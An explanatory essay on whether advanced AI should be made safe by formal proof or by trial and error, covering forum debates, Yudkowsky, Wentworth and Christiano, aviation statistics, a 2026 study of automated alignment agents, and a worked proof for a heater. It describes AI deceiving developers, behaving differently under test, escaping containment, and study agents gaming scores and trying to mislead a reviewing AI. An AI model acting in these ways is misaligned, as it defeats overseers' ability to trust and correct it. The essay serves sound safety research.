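# Formal proof or trial and error in AI safety, and when trial and error is reasonable

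## The dispute and the terms it uses

Formal proof and trial and error are two methods of making an advanced artificial intelligence safe. With formal proof, engineers show mathematically, before they run the system, that it will meet a stated safety condition. With trial and error, they run the system, see what goes wrong, repair it and run it again, which is roughly how aircraft became safe. Writers on AI have argued over the two methods since at least 2010. They disagree more sharply than they would about aircraft because some of them expect that a serious failure of a very capable AI would leave nobody able to repair anything.

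### An exchange in 2012

A compact version of the dispute took place on the forum LessWrong (2012), in a thread opened on 16 November and titled *What does the world look like, the day before FAI efforts succeed?* "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, the forum's usual name at the time for an AI that far exceeds human ability and still acts in humanity's interest. The opening post asked readers to imagine ten in the morning on launch day, when the research is over, the team has tested and retested its code, everyone agrees that the AI is safe, and somebody is about to press "Run". It then asked what must have gone right beforehand.

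Some readers doubted that there would be any such day, since machines overtake people one skill at a time. "If we win," one commenter wrote in defense of the picture, "that sure won't be by trial and error." In this account, the safety team finds the necessary mathematics bit by bit and argues about it until its members agree. Once they can state the solution with mathematical precision, they can write a program that implements it, remove the bugs and prove the program correct. They run it only after that. The order matters because a self-improving program is already dangerous during development, so programmers can't follow their usual practice of running it to see what breaks.

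Another commenter replied that nobody builds technology this way. Nobody proved the first aeroplane or the first space rocket safe, and neither was safe. Engineers may prove something about a design or a model of it, but the sceptic thinks this falls short of proving safety.

The advocate of proof replied with two assumptions. The first is that launch day is a success, which is the premise of the thread. The second is that launch day would have been a failure without extreme precautions, including proof. Together they imply that any team that succeeds must have taken those precautions. The inference is sound, but the premise of the thread is no evidence of how likely success is, so the whole case for proof rests on the second assumption. The advocate also agreed with the sceptic that real developers would most likely skip the proof, and concluded that humanity was doomed by default.

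The sceptic was calmer about the same forecast. Development looked like a frantic race, and provable security would be among the first things dropped. But the sceptic argued that proof often lags far behind the leading edge of computer science anyway, and that engineers have incremental ways of building systems that must not fail. The advocate, a programmer by trade, disputed that proof lags so far behind. Modern type systems (the part of a programming language that rejects whole classes of error before the program runs) and proof assistants (software that checks a proof step by step) had made it feasible, though still laborious, to prove an entire program correct. The advocate thought programmers skip proofs mostly because they take a lot of work and old tools make them harder than necessary.

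The advocate then made two concessions at the end of the same comment. The first was that one could still take precautions without a proof ("just don't prove the thing"). The second was that if people solved safety before capability, designing the AI incrementally by trial and error would be "quite reasonable", although the definite milestone would then be harder to define. The comment doesn't argue for either concession or explain what "solved" would mean. They still matter because they turn a choice between proof and recklessness into a question of what would have to be true before a team could responsibly learn from its mistakes.

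Elsewhere in the thread, a contributor posting as Crude_Dolorium had already sketched worlds that fit both concessions. In the best of them, safety research moves faster than AI research, so people know how to make a superhuman AI friendly by the time anyone can build one. In a much riskier one, the first superhuman AIs have only unreliable safeguards. Their makers give them goals that take few resources to achieve, allow them little or no network access, and keep tools for reading their thoughts and switches for shutting them down. That world survives because, by luck, no really dangerous failure occurs before safer successors replace the early machines. The opening post, which collected such suggestions, listed this one under "sufficiently good", which seems too favourable for a plan that depends so much on luck.

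### The case for proving first

The claim that launch day would go badly without a proof predated the thread. The advocate attributed it to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of future AI, and called it the "Scary Idea", as Ben Goertzel had two years earlier. Goertzel was developing an open-source AI system called OpenCog, and had held the title of Director of Research at SIAI while it helped fund the project. He wrote as a friendly dissenter in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried in October 2010.

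The Scary Idea, as Goertzel worded it, is that anyone who advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities like a person's) without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to bring the human race to an involuntary end. Goertzel accepted that AGI was risky and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. But he rejected the claim that disaster is the probable result of proceeding without a proof.

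He had found no clear written argument for the idea, so he assembled one from conversations and scattered texts. It runs in four steps:

1. Very few of all possible minds would be friendly to people, so a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be.
2. Human values are complex and fragile. An AI whose values only roughly resemble human ones is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for them.
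3. Once an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, it is fairly likely to improve itself at great speed, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless that rapid rise starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably end in an AI that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises. He found the remark about random minds reasonably plausible, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, because designers don't choose AIs at random. The argument also needs the claim that designers who aim for a particular result without a proof usually miss it, and the fragility of human values is meant to support this claim. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed over the centuries, already take many forms, and will keep changing alongside AI.

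On the last step, he had no strong sense of how often an AI that seemed friendly, but had not been proven so, would turn out well after a rapid rise. He thought that would depend on features of the AI that researchers would identify over years of experiment. This is a fair answer to someone who claims to know that the odds are bad, but a weaker one to someone who says that nobody should run the experiment when the odds are unknown and everyone's life is at stake.

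The strength of that rejoinder depends on how quickly AI capabilities would rise. A later forum post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, argued that if a very rapid rise were certain to follow soon after the first AGIs, pursuing a provably friendly design could be right even with a very small chance of success. But nobody knows whether such a rise would follow. The post added that a project that didn't require provable friendliness would probably finish first, so somebody ought to prepare for that case too.

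### The case for learning from early systems

Goertzel wanted theory and experiment to develop together. Researchers would build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video-game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems think and how they behave ethically, and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would then know far more than anyone did in 2010, and would decide collectively whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

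He acknowledged that, if the Scary Idea is true, one of the artificial toddlers may improve itself into something that destroys everybody before the theory is ready. But he argued that a rapid rise is very unlikely until some system has very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and that progress to that point will be somewhat gradual. His plan therefore relies on a visible warning. Mistakes are supposed to stay small until a system reaches that level, at which point people are supposed to stop and choose what to do next.

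Goertzel did not say who would choose, or how they would know that the theory was good enough. He also wrote that the human race is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that lists a pause among its options. He was more worried about malicious people obtaining early systems than about the systems themselves. He also counted delay as a harm, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure.

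*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) restates the positions of both camps without taking a side. Barrett and Baum, who both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, use a fault tree, a diagram borrowed from nuclear safety that traces which combinations of events could produce an accident. In their tree, the accident is a catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

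Barrett and Baum describe two camps. One wants safety measures built into the AI from the start and mathematically proven correct before launch. The proof might show, for example, that the AI's goals will not change as it improves itself. It could give designers high confidence, though not certainty, and it leaves room for further safety measures afterwards. It could also delay the launch, which Barrett and Baum regard as in the spirit of the precautionary principle. The other camp argues against waiting for a proof. A trainer would instead reward and punish the AI as it grows, somewhat as parents do a child, to bias its goals towards safety. This allows an earlier launch, which could matter in a race between projects, but it works only if the AI's abilities grow slowly enough for a trainer to keep up. Supporters of proof also warn that designers may come to believe that goals which looked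 safe in training will remain safe outside it.

Barrett and Baum cite earlier work suggesting that an AI built sooner, on weaker hardware, would tend to gain capability more slowly and so be easier to contain. Building it sooner also leaves less time to design it well. A developer who waits for a proof may therefore end up with a better design, but on faster hardware that makes the AI harder to contain.

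Their tree also shows why proof is not the only conceivable defence. Catastrophe requires six conditions together:

- a runaway improvement to superintelligence is possible at all;
- somebody builds an AI that can start it;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Proof and training both belong to the fourth condition. Confinement, such as cutting the AI off from the outside world, belongs to the third, and it could prevent the catastrophe even if the AI's goals are wrong. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities and call their account of goal safety exploratory, so the tree shows where a defence could act but not how well it would work.

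### The terms

A *formal proof of safety* is a checkable mathematical argument that a system meets a stated safety condition, given stated assumptions. An everyday example is a single-track railway where drivers may be on the line only while they hold a particular token. If there is exactly one token and every driver obeys the rule, we can conclude without a test run that two trains will never be on the line at once. But this only rules out collisions between trains, and the conclusion no longer holds if somebody makes a second token.

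*Trial and error* means running a system, seeing what goes wrong, repairing it and running it again. For example, someone fixing a dripping tap tightens a joint, turns the water back on, and tightens it again if the tap still drips. This requires no theory of plumbing, as long as the leak is visible and a little water won't damage the floor.

A *precaution*, such as a seat belt, makes failure rarer or less harmful without proving that it cannot happen. A team can take precautions and still learn by trial and error. *If a technology may introduce catastrophic risks, how do you develop it?* recounts how the Wright brothers did both. They flew gliders for years before adding a motor, so that a motor failure would then mean a slow descent instead of a fatal fall. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, presents the Wrights as a role model for managing risk, but does not claim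 that their exact pattern applies to AI.

*Takeoff* is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which is too fast for any human intervention, from a soft one, which is slow enough for people to intervene significantly.

An *unrecoverable failure* is one after which nobody can repair the system or undo the harm, such as shredding the only copy of a photograph. People can't retry after such a failure, but they may still be able to practise beforehand, for example by testing the shredder on scrap paper. Much of the dispute is about how much people can learn from such practice.

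People also disagree about which outcomes count as harm. The sceptic in the 2012 thread expected machines to take charge and thought civilisation might well continue afterwards, while the advocate of proof counted any future in which humanity was dead as a defeat. Barrett and Baum assume in their model, without endorsing the view, that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe. They also assume that humans could not make the AI's goals safe once takeoff is over. On that assumption, a mistake in the goals that survived takeoff could not be corrected, whether or not it proved harmful.

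These arguments lead to three positions. Those who would prove first believe that nobody should run an advanced AI until a formal proof shows that it meets its safety condition. Those who would take precautions without a proof accept that the AI may fail, and try to make failures rare and small enough to repair. Those who would iterate freely run each system and fix what goes wrong, trusting that they can recover from any failure.

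## How trial and error makes a technology safe, and where it fails

Two of these three positions don't require a proof, and both rely on people learning from failures. Aviation shows how much such learning can achieve. Nobody has proved that an airliner cannot crash, but passengers on commercial flights are now about 39 times less likely to die than passengers were between 1968 and 1977.

### The loop, step by step

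Trial and error has six steps, and each depends on a condition that a technology may not meet. Suppose an airliner loses a door in flight and crashes.

1. *Run.* Airlines fly the aircraft. Somebody has to accept the risk, and there must be enough flights for rare faults to turn up.
2. *Fail.* The door comes off. The failure must leave enough people and equipment intact for somebody to respond to it.
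3. *Notice.* Nobody overlooks a crashed airliner, but people can easily overlook a worn latch that hasn't given way yet.
4. *Find the cause.* Investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, and trace the loss of the door to the latch. They need evidence that survived the crash and enough engineering knowledge to interpret it.
5. *Repair.* The manufacturer designs a stronger latch, and every airline with the same aircraft has to fit it.
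6. *Check that the repair carries over.* A latch that holds on a test rig must also hold at altitude, after ten years of use, and on a larger version of the aircraft. This works only if the conditions of the check resemble the conditions that follow.

Without the fourth step, an airline can only ground the fleet or change parts and hope the change works. The sixth step is easy to neglect because a repair that doesn't carry over seems to work until the next crash.

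### What aviation learned, and from how many flights

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT Sloan, and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student there, estimated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it. The worldwide figures below come from reports of their work by Fortune (2025) and MIT News. The last column is calculated from those figures by division.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
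|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Flying has become roughly twice as safe each decade, and Barnett compares this in MIT News to the steady doubling of computing power. Progress hasn't slowed so far, though we might expect it to once engineers have fixed the most common faults.

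Commercial aviation has been able to learn from many flights and from continuing accidents. Flight Safety Foundation, using Boeing's data, counted 686 million departures by Western-built commercial jets between 1959 and 2014. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, among nearly 40 million flights. Over the five years to 2025, the industry averaged one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights.

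These rates show that flying became safer, but not which step of the loop made it safer. In *Fatal Accidents*, Airbus credits the new technology in each generation of aircraft and continuous small enhancements, which one would expect a manufacturer to emphasise. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, IATA is concerned that delays in accident investigations hinder further improvements, which suggests that crash investigation matters too. This concern makes sense, because other airlines may keep flying with the same worn latch until somebody identifies it.

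The gains also reached some places later than others. An earlier study by Barnett, reported by MIT News, found a risk of one death per 1.2 million boardings in the least safe group of countries in 2008–2017. That was a third of the previous decade's risk, but more than six times the world average. We can't tell from these figures alone whether known repairs were slow to arrive there or were less effective because of local conditions.

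### A failure that ends the loop

Each of those crashes killed people, but the industry survived to investigate it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers disasters that nobody would be in a position to investigate. He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In one of his examples, the makers of a superintelligent machine ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

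Bostrom argues that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters because these happened many times and humanity as a whole survived them. Humanity can't learn this way from an existential disaster. Seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is therefore "unworkable", and people have to anticipate new threats and pay for prevention in advance. This is a strong argument against waiting for such a disaster, but it doesn't establish that anyone can foresee one. Bostrom's own list of possible disasters includes a category for "something unforeseen".

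Another IEET essay objects that humanity isn't powerful enough to annihilate itself and is strong enough to recover from its design errors. History can't settle this, because anyone alive to look back will find that humanity has recovered so far.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the point to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly SIAI, published it on its website. The list concerns *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, because they survive their mistakes with those. The first critical try comes when a system is so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. People dispute which event that would be. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within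 a hundred years which ideas work. But he argues that they can't retry after that failure, and that they can't wait indefinitely either, because other developers will soon be able to build equally dangerous systems.

Yudkowsky says he is not asking for provable alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that did some very large and useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument is that people must get one particular run right, by whatever method works, so it doesn't by itself favour formal proof.

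He also explains why practice on weaker systems may not prepare people for that run. Developers have to train an AI at a level where its mistakes are harmless, and hope that what it learned still holds at a level where its mistakes are harmful. This is the sixth step of the loop, with a very large gap between the two levels. Some problems, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers, may also not appear until late. If we know nothing else and guess that half of all problems appear before this kind of deception, the other half will appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see. Researchers could try to produce the late problems early, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones and find solutions that still work later.

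Putting deception halfway down the list is a guess, made without any measurement of where it belongs. The argument shows how practice could fall short, but we can't use it to estimate how many problems practice would miss.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Even a small risk of an unrecoverable failure adds up when people take it repeatedly. If each run, meaning something like the deployment of a new and more capable AI, has the same probability *p* of an unrecoverable failure, and the runs are independent, then the probability of surviving *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk per run, the chance of survival is about 50% after 69 runs and about 37% after 100.

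To have a 95% chance of surviving all 100 runs, we must have about a 99.949% chance of surviving each one (the hundredth root of 0.95). This allows a risk of roughly 1 in 1,950 per run.

Aviation's accident rate is tolerable because flying can continue after a crash. There is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which at nearly 40 million flights a year means about seven a year. If any fatal accident ended aviation for good, the chance of aviation lasting even one year at this rate would be roughly one in a thousand.

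The formula leaves out learning. If *p* starts at 1% but repairs halve it after every ten runs, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. But these repairs have to come from failures that people survive, so trial and error can protect people from an unrecoverable failure only if smaller failures reveal its causes.

The formula also assumes that the risk in each run is independent of the others. If there is instead a 1% chance that the design contains a fatal flaw, and any such flaw would take effect on the first run, the chance of surviving all 100 runs is 99%. New versions of an AI probably fall between these two cases, since they share parts of their design but also gain abilities that earlier versions lacked.

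### Other ways for the loop to fail

People can also stop learning from trial and error long before a disaster. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, who calls trial and error "iterative design", lists ways this could happen with AI. He begins with two familiar ones. In a fast takeoff, the first system to make the jump has to be right the first time, because people don't get a second try. And if an AI behaves well in order to deceive people, they don't notice a problem to fix. But Wentworth regards some more ordinary failures as more robust.

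Trial and error can fail when people hide a problem while trying to fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which people judge an AI's outputs and training makes the AI produce more of what they approve, works in much the same way. The training removes faults that the judges see, but it also favours faults that they systematically overlook, even in an AI too weak to deceive anyone deliberately.

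Wentworth calls RLHF uniquely terrible for this reason. "Uniquely" seems too strong because, as he later says, the same thing can happen whenever developers train a system until they no longer see a problem. He also considers the objection that humanity has survived even though real organisations hide problems all the time. He answers that wiping out humanity was hard with 20th-century abilities.

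People may also not know what to look for. Suppose that an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly in every test. Nobody asks whether it is easy to turn into a bomb, and the plans soon spread across the internet. Testing wouldn't have prompted anyone to ask, because the generator does exactly what its users wanted. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became visible only after decades of large-scale use. An AI could warn people about such dangers, but Wentworth doubts that they could always check the warning, just as a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder would have no easy way to tell whether a strange powder would explode.

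Finally, people may get only what they measure. Wentworth quotes a scenario by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick result to check. Trial and error requires people to recognise a failure when it happens, and Wentworth thinks working out what we want from AI is itself a central part of the problem.

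This last difficulty matters more for some aims than for others. People may never agree on whether an AI has made society better, but they can agree that it shouldn't kill anyone or break into a hospital's computers. Trial and error can still work on such clear failures, as long as people can see them and survive them.

### Should research aim where the loop fails?

Wentworth argues that if trial and error can handle alignment, people will probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in worlds where trial and error fails, so Wentworth concludes that research meant to reduce the danger should mostly aim at those worlds.

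The first part of this is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A researcher also needs to know how much difference the work would make. In some worlds, the problem may be so difficult that almost nothing helps. In others, the loop might fail if companies carried on as usual, but succeed if researchers found better ways to notice faults.

An example with invented numbers shows why these middle cases matter. Suppose they have a 20% probability, and research on better testing would raise the chance of survival in them from 40% to 60%. That research would add four percentage points to the overall chance of survival. If the hardest worlds have a 50% probability, and research aimed at them would raise survival there from 2% to 6%, it would add only two points. But if the middle cases have a probability of just 2%, research on better testing would add less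 than half a point, and Wentworth's priority would be the right one.

Companies already fix the faults that customers complain about, and Wentworth doubts that a few more rounds of the same work would often decide the outcome. He is also nearly certain that trial and error will fail to align an AGI. Someone who shares these beliefs has good reason to follow his advice. Without them, the observation that people survive where trial and error works is not enough to support it.

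Some research also changes whether the trial-and-error loop works. A method that exposes hidden faults is meant for a world where the loop fails, and would make it work there. Asking which step of the loop is broken and whether anyone can fix it is therefore more useful than dividing worlds into those where the loop works and those where it fails.

### What people can learn before the critical try

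In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* does allow for learning from weaker systems, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of that learning carries over to the critical try.

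Christiano expects much of what developers learn from weaker AIs to apply to stronger ones. He doubts that developers will ever need one great leap from low to high intelligence, since they can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually increase. He also thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they lose, but if they solve it, they can go on to study whatever problems it was concealing. On this view, the problems Yudkowsky expects to appear only at high intelligence don't greatly change the overall odds. The argument is reasonable, but it requires people to know when they have really solved deception and to have enough time left for the problems that come afterwards.

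Trial and error is less risky in research than on products. A company that waits for its product to fail takes the full risk of the failure. Researchers can train a small model to have a particular fault, or test their safeguards against an AI told to evade them, and fail hundreds of times without endangering anyone. The sixth step then becomes the difficult one, because the experiment has to resemble the system that people will eventually run, and an AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

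Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us'" to solve it until it is too late. An airline whose aircraft keep crashing has to fix the problem or lose its passengers, but an AI company may be able to sell its systems for years without repairing a more serious fault. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

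### Evidence from repairing known faults

Recent experiments show how well trial and error works when the fault is known and failure does little harm. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an automated agent that reduced several such faults in language models with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger test. Its current title fits the evidence better than the original, in which they claimed that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, without limiting the claim to well-characterized ones.

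Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, revealing private information, and *sycophancy*, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, they set five AI agents to work on a small language model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the small model, trained it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. This continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

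The score came from three to five *benchmarks*, which are standard tests of the fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance between the model's original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

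The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the distance depending on the fault, according to Anthropic, with an average of 85% for deception over several runs. Chen and colleagues then found that, on all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This fits Wentworth's worry about getting what we measure, and suggests that using several different measurements can reduce the problem.

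For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had a single attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The result may reflect the value of retries more than the quality of the agents' ideas, particularly since agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

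In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the repaired model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to the situation that matters, where a weaker system helps to align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation used for the final score, so the result is weaker evidence that the repair carries over to other settings.

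Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, while others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the cheats became a reported method. They were easy to catch partly because the agents often wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

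Tests for all ten faults existed before the work began, so the agents could skip much of the work of noticing faults, the step Wentworth worries about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't measure its progress on a fault that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that some harder faults may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, which would allow far fewer attempts than a 30-minute experiment. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because developers get quicker feedback on what an AI can do than on whether it is safe.

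## How a proof of safety is built

A proof can cover every run that a mathematical description allows, whereas a test covers only the runs that somebody has made. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out how such proofs might work for AI. It argues that testing alone is too weak for dangerous systems. OpenAI, for example, examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

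### Specification, world model and verifier

The scheme has three parts. The first, the *specification*, states precisely what the system must or must not do. Engineers already write specifications for many machines, such as a rule that a drone must stay inside a certain region. A rule against giving harmful advice is much harder to write, because somebody has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. To use this definition, people must still choose the default and put a number on every outcome. Their paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would give, from none (level 0) to a complete encoding of everything people might want in every situation (level 7). Hand-written rules about a few limited properties are at level 3.

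The *world model* describes mathematically what could happen after each action. Without one, a proof can cover only what an AI outputs, not what the output does to anybody. The model can list a set of things that a person might do next instead of making an exact prediction, and the proof must then hold for all of them. Some world models are simulators that a computer has learned from data and that nobody can read. Others are causal models that experts have checked, or models proved to follow from the laws of physics.

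The *verifier* takes the AI, the specification and the world model, and produces a guarantee. In the paper's notation, the AI's policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on what the AI has seen and done so far. The world model *m* gives the possible results of each action in each state. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the pair (π, *m*), such as the probability that nothing forbidden happens. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the value is in a range that people have decided to accept.

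Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but checking one is mechanical and can take as little as a few hundred lines of code. People therefore don't need to trust, or even understand, whoever or whatever found it.

### A heater that must not pass 100 degrees

Suppose an electric heater warms a tank of water. Once a minute, a controller reads a thermometer and switches the heater on or off for the next minute. The specification is that the water never passes 100 degrees.

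Let *T*ₖ be the true temperature at the start of minute *k*, and *M*ₖ the thermometer's reading. Let *u*ₖ be 1 if the heater is on during that minute and 0 if it is off. The update rule is

*T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ + *g*ₖ*u*ₖ − *l*ₖ

where *g*ₖ is the rise that the heater causes when it is on, and *l*ₖ is the drop as heat escapes. We don't know either number exactly, so the world model only limits them:

- the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree, so *T*ₖ ≤ *M*ₖ + 1;
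- the heater never adds more than 3 degrees in a minute, so *g*ₖ ≤ 3;
- the surroundings never warm the tank, so *l*ₖ ≥ 0.

The controller may switch the heater on only if the thermometer reads 96 or less. We want to show that *T*ₖ ≤ 100 for every *k*. This statement is an *invariant*, which means it is true at the start and every step keeps it true. We prove it by induction over the time steps.

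*Start.* The water goes in cold, so *T*₀ ≤ 100.

*Step.* Suppose *T*ₖ ≤ 100. If the heater is off, then *T*ₖ₊₁ = *T*ₖ − *l*ₖ, which is at most 100 because *l*ₖ isn't negative. If the heater is on, the reading was at most 96, so

*T*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *T*ₖ + 3 ≤ (*M*ₖ + 1) + 3 ≤ 96 + 1 + 3 = 100.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of minutes. It also holds between readings if we assume the limits on heating and cooling apply at every moment within each minute.

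The assumptions enter in the line that ends in 96 + 1 + 3. The engineer chose the 96, but the 1 and the 3 are claims about a real thermometer and heater, and algebra can't establish whether they are true. The case where the heater is off also depends on the switch working and the surroundings being cool.

A failed proof can also be useful. If the engineer raises the limit from 96 to 97, the last line of the proof gives 101, and the steps before it show how the tank would overheat. The thermometer shows 97, the water is actually at 98, and the heater adds 3 degrees.

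The proof doesn't depend on how the controller decides when to heat water that is below the limit. A large neural network could make that decision, as long as a simple switch cuts the power whenever the reading is above 96. The proof would cover only the switch and the tank, so we wouldn't need to understand the network.

### Weaker guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees that fall short of certainty. Their scale for verifiers runs from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier gives a *sound bound* on the probability of failure, meaning that the probability under the world model is no higher than the bound. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero.

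A guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for *n* steps whenever the model is right, then the system stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the thermometer has a one-in-a-million chance each minute of being wrong by more than 1 degree. The heater has at least a 99.86% chance of getting through a day safely, but the guaranteed minimum for a year is only about 59%. The real chance may be much higher, since a bad reading doesn't always make the tank overheat.

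The paper also allows estimates that get closer to the truth the longer a computer works on them. For example, a program might try more and more combinations of temperature and sensor error, and would eventually cover them all. But this alone gives little indication of how much remains to be covered after an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore count a guarantee as strong only from level 8 up, where the verifier can also report how much it hasn't covered yet.

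Engineers can make verification easier by limiting what they try to prove. For example, they might prove that an AI is safe for one day, and shut it down at the end of the day unless a new proof is ready. They can also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup system if they see any. A self-driving car needs such a backup because it can't safely switch itself off on a motorway.

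### What proofs of real software have cost

The proof about the heater took a few lines of algebra. A well-known proof about a working program concerns seL4, an operating-system *kernel*, the central part that controls what every other program on the computer may do. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's code behaves only in ways its specification allows. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, plus 600 lines of lower-level assembly code that were assumed to be correct. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or some 23 lines for each line of C.

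The proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only about two. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a program of a million lines would need more than 1,200 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the code. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size.

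The US defence research agency DARPA later ran a programme called HACMS, in which experts tried to hack into vehicles that used seL4 and other verified components. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack, even on a helicopter with a crew. This supports the 2012 proof advocate's claim that people can prove a whole program correct, though seL4 is small and its proof was expensive.

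Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could spread such costs over many systems. Developers have to repeat thorough tests for each new AI, but they could reuse a good specification and much of the machinery for proving that an AI meets it. This works only if the machinery can handle the new AI.

### What people can prove about neural networks

Programmers wrote seL4 line by line, and each line has a purpose that a proof can use. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from its parameters, a large collection of numbers that training has adjusted. Researchers can still prove things about a network, but usually only that its output stays within certain limits for every input in some small range. They might prove, for example, that an image classifier still recognises a particular photo of a stop sign if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker.

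Even this is hard. In a common design, each unit of the network adds up its inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. Each unit therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

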